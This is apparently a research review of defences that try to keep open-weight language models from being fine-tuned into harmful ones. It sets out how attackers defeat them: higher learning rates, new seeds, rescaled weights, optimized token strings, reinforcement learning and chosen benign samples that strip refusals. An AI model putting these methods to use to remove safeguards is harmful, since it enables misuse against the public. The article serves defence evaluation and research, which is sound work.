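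The attack on every defended model used LoRA and 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Three passes through the data took 3,375 steps of eight examples each. The attack was repeated at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and the model was saved at 21 checkpoints, most of them early in the run. This made 72 runs on defended models, plus 12 on the same models without a defence. At each checkpoint, a judge model scored the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests with StrongREJECT, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured capability.

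In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so any delay was usually short.

Finishing above the starting score is an easy test for an attacker to pass, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so using any of the six defences made almost no difference to the final score.

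An attacker may not have to sacrifice much capability to make a model harmful. Fine-tuning a Vaccine-defended Llama 2 at the highest learning rate raised its harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and its capability from 0.451 to 0.537.

In other runs, the model lost capability as it became more harmful. Zephyr with CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521 in harmfulness and fell from 0.574 to 0.501 in capability. This relative loss of about 13% is slightly more than TamperBench allows, though the two were measured on different questions. Qwen3 with VAA lost much more capability, falling from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. An attacker could stop at an earlier checkpoint, but this model lost capability at every learning rate as it became more harmful.

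The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was less capable even before any attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. Weaker models tend to give less useful harmful answers, which could explain some of the low harmfulness score, but probably not all of it, since VAA on Qwen3 became far more harmful at similar or lower capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this as a more general trade-off, in which methods that withstand repeated rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

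The experiment has several limits. The researchers ran each attack with only one random seed. They varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples it used, so every step after 1,125 reused earlier examples. They tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey, and none of the six works by removing harmful information, as RepNoise does. They used the same 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the defences and to measure capability afterwards. The longest attack ran for 3,375 steps, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail in a longer one.

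The early parts of the curves probably make the defences look stronger than they are. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak over the first 337 steps, so at step 104 it was still below a third of its maximum. An attacker who planned to stop after 104 steps would have raised it faster. Each early point therefore shows a long attack in progress, which may have done less harm than an attack planned to end at that step.

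### How long earlier attacks ran

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on models pretrained on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology knowledge. Many earlier studies stopped much sooner. The paper lists the longest attacks from ten papers that tried to recover such knowledge by fine-tuning models with at least a billion parameters. Those papers are by Hu, Fan, Che, Sheshadri, Muhamed, Tamirisa, Qi, Qian, Łucki and their colleagues, and by Deeb and Roger.

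| Paper | Most distinct examples | Most examples per step | Most steps | Steps × examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
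| Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the number of examples the model processed, counting repeats, because a paper's largest values may come from different experiments. Steps alone are a poor measure of an attack's training budget. Łucki's team ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa's, but its model may have processed only a twentieth as many examples. In Zloczower and colleagues' attack, the model processed at most 27,000 examples.

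In four of the ten earlier papers, no attack ran for more than 20 steps. This isn't always a fault, because some of the papers are about attacks rather than defences, and an attack that breaks a safeguard in 16 steps doesn't need to run longer. But if a 16-step attack fails, the result is very weak evidence about an attacker who can run 1,000 steps. The table gives the full length of each run, which can be longer than the attack needed. O'Brien and colleagues mention Qi's team as an example.

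The difference between steps and examples may also explain part of the gap between the thousands of examples in defence papers and the several hundred steps that outside testers find. Ten thousand examples take 1,250 steps at eight examples per step, but about 156 at 64 per step. However, *Open Technical Problems* also reports that leading safety-training and unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps, which the difference in units can't explain.

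### Which budget is realistic?

A defence only has to withstand the attackers it is meant to stop, so its designers need to decide who those attackers are. The forum post *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* (Rosati, 2024) describes the goal as making harmful training impossible, hard or expensive, for example relative to an imagined attacker's computing budget. A commenter asked what budget Rosati had in mind, pointing out that the RepNoise paper's attack, a single pass through 10,000 examples, was tiny compared with pretraining.

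The commenter suggested assuming an attacker budget of at least $1 million if the concern was the open-source community unlocking models, and 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch if the concern was a state or a large terrorist group. The commenter saw no promising way to stop the second kind of attacker. Rosati agreed that his team's attacks were "baby" sized and that researchers still had to work out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to defeat it. He accepted that defences wouldn't affect a group able to train its own model, but still thought it valuable to stop everyone else. He suggested that such defences would matter more if governments could trace attempts to train large models from scratch.

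A percentage of the training cost can be a small sum. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained all their 6.9-billion-parameter models under a computing contract worth $476,000. One percent of that is $4,760, which many individuals could afford. They used far less training text than developers use for commercial models of similar size, so a commercial model would cost more to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the same 1% to 10% would be $1 million to $10 million.

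*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) groups attackers by budget and compares each budget level with what real attacks and AI projects have cost.

| Attacker's money | What it has paid for, or could |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Consumer access to leading AI models |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe from 1994 to 2013 cost this much or less |
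| $50,000 to $1 million | A dedicated group of graphics processors for fine-tuning open-weight models; the September 11 attacks, at about $900,000 in 2026 dollars |
| $1 million to $10 million | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI simulated |
| Over $10 million | Pretraining a frontier model; the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin programme, at about $69 million |

Removing refusals from a small model belongs near the top of this table. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a run costs $50, a hobbyist with $1,000 can afford 20 of them. Zhang also describes a category used by the research organization RAND, in which one skilled person has a few weeks and up to $10,000. That is enough for 200 runs, or five searches as thorough as TamperBench's. If a small model's defence fails after a few hundred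 steps, the price of computing won't stop anyone from breaking it.

Lack of skill might still stop some people. Zhang puts direct changes to a model's weights in the fourth of five levels of technical ability, which he calls "expert". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning with published tools in the second of four levels, within reach of skilled developers using a single machine. For removing refusals alone, the lower estimate seems more realistic, because the attacker can follow a published method without understanding much of it. Larger models are harder to attack because, as Tse and colleagues point out, fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

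But most users don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves. Tse and colleagues explain that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems* reports that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Defenders should therefore plan for the budget of the best-equipped group willing to share its work, which makes the commenter's figure of $1 million for the open-source community more reasonable than it sounds. Such a group may also be easier to find than a terrorist cell, since many people remove refusals for reasons other than causing harm.

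A state can afford the 1% to 10% budget that the commenter proposed, and some states could train a comparable model themselves. None of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested raises an attacker's costs close to that level.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b simulated an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million, which gives an idea of what an attacker can do with more money. Removing refusals was relatively easy, and the researchers concentrated on making the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity.

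In biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals. The model remained weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made a training set for that skill. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

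The extra training achieved less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, and its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed actions added no more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

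An attacker could also use computing power to make repeated attempts. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses might make that many attempts unnoticed, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

For this model, then, an attacker with a small budget could achieve much of what one with a large budget could, because removing refusals took little training and further training added relatively little. This may not hold for other models. OpenAI lists reasons why it may have underestimated a determined attacker: its training sets were small, its software tools were simple, and it did no further pretraining to restore the hazardous material it had filtered out. A real attacker might therefore do better than the study did, despite its title. Some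 of the specialist data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, so data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power for this kind of training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models, because small increases could eventually add up to a dangerous level. They expected that even small open-weight models could reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

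Developers therefore have reason to repeat the test with each more capable model, but gpt-oss was still the only example in *Open Technical Problems* in March 2026. Zhang found a related gap in developers' published safety policies. The AI company Magic describes one attacker in detail, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. But major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they are concerned about.

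Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has since endorsed this kind of testing. In its November 2026 framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety (Tse et al.), Z.AI calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, and recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. The framework also describes the staged release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. The framework's account of this release gives no results from adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unclear how large an attack budget, if any, Z.AI tested against.

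## Does protection hold when the attack differs from the one it was trained against?

An attacker can use different harmful examples, a higher learning rate or another random seed without needing more training steps than the attack the defender simulated. These changes can defeat a defence that works only against attacks close to the simulated one, and a test that repeats the simulated attack won't reveal the weakness.

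Suppose Heron's developer built its defence by simulating an attacker who uses LoRA to train the weights it was about to release on one collection of dangerous questions and answers. A real attacker can collect new harmful examples, train all the weights instead of using LoRA, or alter Heron's weights before training begins.

### Random seeds and shuffled data

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small variations. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples among other things, was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. Changes to the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the data, or the template that wraps each prompt were also enough.

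Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, confirmed part of this in a revised version of their paper. Qi, Wei and colleagues had found that TAR's protection after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the examples. Tamirisa and colleagues reproduced the effect and traced it to a software library that had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks had shuffled the data in the same orders as in TAR's training. They fixed this and repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The protection held for about 500 steps each time and varied after that, and they stand by their claim for 500 steps.

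They also found that the data meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities contained much of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. This left the model open to attack through prompts alone. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the model.

The revised results are averages over three seeds, so they can hide one that works much better for the attacker.

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, has reached a similar conclusion about existing defences. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which he also led, cites Qi, Wei and colleagues as evidence that these methods fail under systematic testing.

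A developer can respond by simulating more kinds of attack. Attackers who trained a model protected by an early version of TAR first on harmless text and then on hazardous biology raised its accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to TAR's training, the figure fell to 29.7%, even though the test attacks ran for 500 steps. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two attacks of this kind account for only about two points of that drop, so the extra training also helped against others.

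### Learning rates

Nguyen and colleagues attacked three defended versions of Llama 2 7B with purely harmful data and varied only the learning rate. The table shows the harmful scores, with each learning rate relative to the one in their tests of longer training.

| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 28.5% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| Same | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 times | 56.1% | 9.6% | 34.3% |
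| 10 times | 55.8% | 54.5% | 47.9% |
| 50 times | 54.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 100 times | 54.9% | 56.1% | 54.5% |

RepNoise holds up well at five times the original rate, where it does far better than BECON, but it fails at ten times. At the original rate it does far worse than BECON, so their ranking depends on which rates are tested.

A higher learning rate can partly replace longer training, because each step moves the weights further. With BECON, ten times the learning rate gave a harmful score of 47.9%, and ten times as many passes at the original rate gave 50.2%. An attacker can therefore get much of the effect of ten times as much training without taking more steps, at least until the steps become so large that training breaks down. This means a cap on the number of steps restricts an attacker less if the threat model leaves the learning rate open.

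Defenses meant to keep a model from relearning hazardous biology can also fail when the attacker raises the learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* (Rosati et al.) measured how many training steps an attacker needed to raise accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 60%. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B reached only 31% after 510 steps. At five times that rate it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at thirty times after about 66. The RepNoise version reached 47% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but passed 60% after 40 steps at five times that rate. The ordinary Llama model took 30 steps at the same higher rate, though it started at 48% and had less to relearn.

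None of the ten earlier methods in this test resisted the attack at every learning rate. One of them, a model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on filtered data, was at 48% after 510 steps at one rate but passed 60% after about 126 steps at three times that rate.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* varies the data, the training procedure and the initial weights separately. Most of its experiments use image models. IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP alter the image generator Stable Diffusion so that others can't easily fine-tune it to imitate particular artists. CLAMP and the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues protect an image classifier from learning certain tasks, such as telling car models apart.

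For each method, the researchers began with the attack used in its original evaluation, then changed one element and kept the rest fixed. They gave the unprotected model the same training and calculated

protection = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀,

where U₀ is how well the unprotected model learns the forbidden task and U₁ is how well the protected one does. If images from the unprotected model reach a similarity of 0.80 to the artist's style and those from the protected model reach 0.60, the protection is 25. Zero means that the defence makes no difference, and a negative number means that the protected model learns the task better.

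The following figures are averages over five artists.

| What the attacker changes | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training images come from another image generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions describe the style without naming the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Images contain slight random noise | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Images contain slight noise optimized against the protected model | 12.6 | 23.5 |
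| New images, new captions and optimized noise together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate is ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Initial weights are rescaled | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The higher learning rate reduced protection the most on average and is also the easiest change to make. It did so by raising the protected model's similarity scores in every case, by up to 0.209, while the unprotected model's scores moved by at most 0.024. MIMA, which protects several artists at once, did even worse at this rate, with its average protection falling from 20.8 to −5.3.

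The condition-number method gave less protection when the attacker switched optimizers. When the attacker used Adam, a common optimizer that gives each weight its own step size, instead of plain gradient descent, protection fell from 35.6 to 10.1 on one car-recognition task and from 5.6 to 0.9 on recognizing flowers. Protection also weakened when the defender trained on synthetic photographs instead of real ones. This is a problem because a defender may not have the data that an attacker would use.

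A defence can depend on a detail of the simulated attack, in this case the artist's name in the captions. In the layers that connect text to images, immunization amplified the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, compared with 11 to 15 times for other artists' names. A caption that describes the brushwork and colours without the name avoids the direction that the defence changed most.

The researchers then let the defender prepare for some of these changes. They trained IMMA with five captions instead of one, but its protection still fell when the attacker left out the name, from 15.2 to 4.4 for the painter Thomas Kinkade. All five captions contained the name, so they did little to prepare IMMA for its absence. The researchers also immunized and attacked models at three times the original learning rate, and protection remained below its original level for every artist with both IMMA and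 CLAMP. TAR's designers had more success when they added an attack to its training. Anticipating an attack can therefore help, but a developer can't assume that it will.

### The language-model results

The study's language-model experiments are much narrower. They test only CLAMP, on three models of about two billion parameters or fewer from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and the attacker changes only the data. The experiments use 596 examples to build the defence, 238 for the attack and 358 for the test.

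After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the protected models gave harmful answers to between 0.56% and 4.81% of test requests, depending on the model and the judge. Adding a string of tokens, optimized against the protected model, to each harmful training request raised this rate to between 59.8% and 82.3%. The best of 128,000 random strings gave rates 46 to 67 percentage points lower, so the optimization mattered. Finding the optimized string takes extra computing power, unlike changing the learning rate. The attack resembles jailbreak-tuning, which also adds wording to the harmful training examples.

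The published scores imply that, under the ordinary attack, one of the models gave harmful answers to only about 6% of requests even without CLAMP. With the optimized string, that model gave harmful answers to 57.8% of requests without CLAMP and 59.8% with it. CLAMP had therefore looked effective against an attack that did little harm anyway, and it gave no useful protection against the stronger one.

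These results are good evidence that resistance to one set of training examples may not carry over to another. They don't show how CLAMP responds to a new learning rate or rescaled weights in a language model, or how Booster, TAR and the other language-model defences would perform under the same tests. The image results can suggest what to look for, but the tasks differ. An attacker copying an artist's style has to teach the image generator a skill that the defender tried to remove, whereas an aligned language model can often already answer the harmful request, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

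### The same answers from different weights

Rescaling the initial weights weakened IMMA and CLAMP without changing the released model's outputs. This is possible because different sets of weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training.

Take a model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab. It gives the same answers with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01. Let g be the slope of the loss as the product ab changes. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes a by −ηbg and b by −ηag, so the product changes by approximately

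−ηg(a² + b²).

The term in brackets is 2 for the first pair of weights and slightly over 10,000 for the second, so a learning rate that works for the first pair will make the second overshoot by far too much. The attacker has to cut the rate by a factor of about 5,000, and in a larger model the other weights would then hardly move.

A defender can use this to slow training down, but an attacker can speed it up again by changing 100 and 0.01 back to 1 and 1. Such rescaling is also a problem for defences such as Booster and BECON, which try to make the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights. The gradient has a length of about 1.4|g| with 1 and 1, and about 100|g| with 100 and 0.01. How flat the loss is therefore depends on both what the model does and how its weights represent that function. An attacker may be able to make a flat loss steeper without changing any of the model's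 answers.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* turns the idea into a defence called SpecDef. A weight matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α, then inserts layers that cancel the added stretching. Scores on general tests hardly change. With α = 1,000,000, harmful fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B broke the model within ten steps at every learning rate tested. Small values of α can instead make the attack faster, because the same learning rate now produces larger changes.

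An attacker who notices the layers SpecDef adds can easily reverse it by multiplying each one into its neighbour, which restores an ordinary model. Rosati's team therefore considered defenders who hide the stretching better. If the largest singular value in the model is M, an attacker can replace each layer with k layers that do the same job, none of which stretches its input by a factor of more than M^(1/k). For example, three layers that each stretch by a factor of 100 can replace one that stretches by a factor of 1,000,000. The model grows in proportion to k, but k only has to grow with the logarithm of M, so the defender gains little by making M larger.

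They tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters that lost its refusals within ten steps when undefended. With α = 100,000 in every layer, the attacker needed a model about four times as large to restore normal training. Raising α a hundredfold, to 10 million, increased the required size by a factor of only two and a half, to about ten times that of the original model, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

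That increase in size would deter hardly anyone when the model is so small. Making one of the largest open-weight models several times larger would seriously hinder a hobbyist, though not a state. The researchers think methods like SpecDef could be useful against accidental loss of safeguards, where nobody is trying to reverse them, but SpecDef currently blocks harmless fine-tuning too.

Their proof assumes that only the weight matrices give a defender unlimited control over training speed, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of protection. The researchers suggest looking at hardware that verifies what it runs, and at forms of encryption that let people use a model without seeing its weights.

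### Switching to reinforcement learning

An attacker can also change the training objective. Feng and colleagues compared harmful reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that the models trained with reinforcement learning lost 25.2% less performance on ordinary tasks. These models also did 50.1% better on WMDP-Evil, which the researchers adapted from WMDP to cover complex harmful tasks that require knowledge and reasoning.

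Most defences are designed to resist training on fixed harmful answers. Reinforcement learning instead reinforces whichever of the model's own answers score well, so it can change the weights in a different way. This probably explains why RepNoise and CTRAP gave so little protection against it.

TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, removes the variety that reinforcement learning depends on. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and gives answer i the advantage

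Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its score, R̄ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If four answers score 0, 0, 1 and 1, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the model gives the same refusal four times, every score equals the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Feng and colleagues measure variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Simply minimizing entropy on a set of harmful questions didn't generalize to new questions. They therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence too, with low entropy as the reward, so that the model trained on a wide range of its own answers.

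A second component, the Token Noiser, adds a little random noise to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens when the model processes a harmful question. These tokens hardly affect normal output. Harmful reinforcement learning shifts probability towards them, which amplifies the noise until the model can no longer perform the task. Like SEAM and CTRAP, this defense makes the model self-destruct, but it targets a different kind of training.

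TokenBuncher reduced harmful scores by an average of 52.4% across three models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms, compared with an average of 6.4% for the earlier defences. After the attack, accuracy on WMDP-Evil was lower than before any attack. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.3%.

Feng and colleagues also tested TokenBuncher against attacks designed to get around it. The defence still worked when they changed the training settings, used moderately different harmful questions, or rewarded the model for more varied answers. For attackers who start with supervised training and then switch to reinforcement learning, they combined TokenBuncher with a second defence, SEAM. With both in place, the attack damaged the model's usefulness. A developer who expects both kinds of training may therefore need both defences.

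The evidence described here for TokenBuncher comes from its designers, like the early evidence for RepNoise and TAR. TokenBuncher was not among the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested or the four in the immunization study.

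## Do safeguards survive when a model is fine-tuned into an expert for one task?

Many people use open-weight models that someone else has fine-tuned. In the Heron example, a medical software firm fine-tunes the hardened model. Clinics and attackers then download the firm's version, which Heron's developer never tested.

The firm may weaken Heron's refusals by accident, or someone else may deliberately weaken them by training Heron on harmless-looking data. In both cases the harmful ratio p is zero. An attacker may also take the finished medical model and train it further on openly harmful data. Researchers have studied accidental weakening in some detail, but have hardly studied attacks that start from a finished expert model.

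### Accidental loss

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned four aligned Llama and Qwen models on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The share of harmful answers rose in all eight cases. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 5.0% of the time before fine-tuning, 27.8% after the maths training and 12.5% after the biomedical training.

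Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards while leaving its reasoning mostly intact. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested this in models that take spoken input. For one of them, Kimi-Audio, harmless training raised the success rate of harmful requests by 53 percentage points on one benchmark, while the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 5.3 points.

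Among published medical models, the effect of fine-tuning on safety varies. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several of them with the general models they were fine-tuned from and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The paper's explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which may make it less likely to refuse.

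Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, investigated why fine-tuning weakens safeguards. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, from which they had removed safety-related questions. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset and repeated every run with five random seeds. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The share of requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially for both models on both datasets.

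The researchers then trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose far less, and with Dolly's questions it fell after the first pass through the data. Fine-tuning itself therefore can't explain most of the loss of safety, which seems to depend on how much the new answers differ from the model's own.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the experiments used the pretrained versions, part of the increase came from teaching the models to answer instructions, not from removing refusals.

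### Why two tests can disagree about the same expert

After four passes through Dolly, Fraser and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Part of this variation arose because the models generated text partly at random. One fine-tuned Llama model received the same request for abuse of Asian students twice, refusing once and complying once. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before.

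Average harmfulness can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

A year later, several of the same researchers ran a larger study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four aligned models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, checked the answers. The table shows the share of answers it classified as harmful for the version of each model that was most accurate at its new task.

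| Model | Before | School maths (GSM8K) | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science (ARC) | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Training on harmless data made Qwen3 4B look much safer in three cases and much less safe in one, ARC. The ARC result is probably misleading. Models trained on ARC learned to reply with a single letter, and they often did the same when they received a harmful request. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply like "C" would not help anyone do harm.

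That doesn't make such a model safe, because an attacker could phrase the harmful request as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety tests in the format the expert was trained on and always measuring whether its answers are coherent.

The choice of judge can change the result even when the answers are coherent. SORRY-Bench's judge measures whether the model complied, whereas Llama Guard classifies whether the content is harmful. As the one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for longer on Alpaca, its compliance rose overall and its harmfulness fell. Both measurements could be right, since a model can agree to a request and then write something harmless.

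The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on which requests are used in the test. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests selected for clearly harmful intent. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found similar variation between benchmarks in guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. Training on Alpaca raised the overall attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, but the increase was 13.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.2 on another.

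These choices can lead to very different conclusions. Djuhera's and Vishnubhotla's teams both fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with LoRA and used Llama Guard as the judge, but their requests and training settings differed. Harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 28.3% in the main test by Djuhera's team, and from 5.1% to 6.9% in the one by Vishnubhotla's. A firm that tests its expert model once, on one benchmark, can't tell which of these situations it is in.

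### Harmless data as an attack

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that a few harmless examples weaken a model's safeguards far more than the rest. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time and had GPT-4 grade, on a scale of 1 to 5, its answers to 330 harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmfulness with Alpaca | Harmfulness with Dolly |
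|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Openly harmful examples gave 3.55, so the chosen ones did about as much damage. The researchers had already removed entries with malicious prompts or explicitly harmful content, so a filter for such content would find nothing in the rest. The average effect of random harmless data is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do with harmless data.

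The attack makes the model somewhat less capable. Its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell by roughly a third, from 5.40 to 3.85 with Alpaca and to 3.48 with Dolly, although 100 random examples lowered it even further.

The method mainly helps an attacker get past a fine-tuning service's filters, or target a firm that builds an expert from a public dataset without knowing that someone has planted such examples in it.

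A fine-tuning service may have other protections. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service, and the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original. The training log showed a safety evaluation, and they suspect that OpenAI had added its own safeguards. The researchers used ordinary examples rather than specially chosen ones, so their result doesn't show whether the service would have stopped Guan's attack.

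### Do hardened models keep their protection?

Most of these experiments used models with ordinary safety training. A developer who has hardened a model wants to know whether the hardening also survives harmless fine-tuning.

TAR's safeguards survived fine-tuning on economics texts in a test by Tamirisa and colleagues, who had used TAR to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned two protected models for two passes through the data. Accuracy on biosecurity questions went from 28.1% to 30.1% in one model, and accuracy on chemical security questions went from 28.4% to 27.5% in the other. All four scores are close to the level of guessing. The two models' accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% and from 58.6% to 62.8%.

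Economics is an easy case, though, because economics texts have little in common with hazardous biology. The learning rate was also low. Most of TAR's test attacks used one of two learning rates, and this one was a tenth of the lower. Higher rates have broken TAR before. A medical firm would train on material much closer to hazardous biology, perhaps at a higher rate.

The paper also lists as a limitation that when TAR successfully resists an attack, the model's other abilities suffer too. Honest users therefore risk ending up with a poor expert model unless they keep the restricted material out of their data, which is simple for an economist but hard for a virologist.

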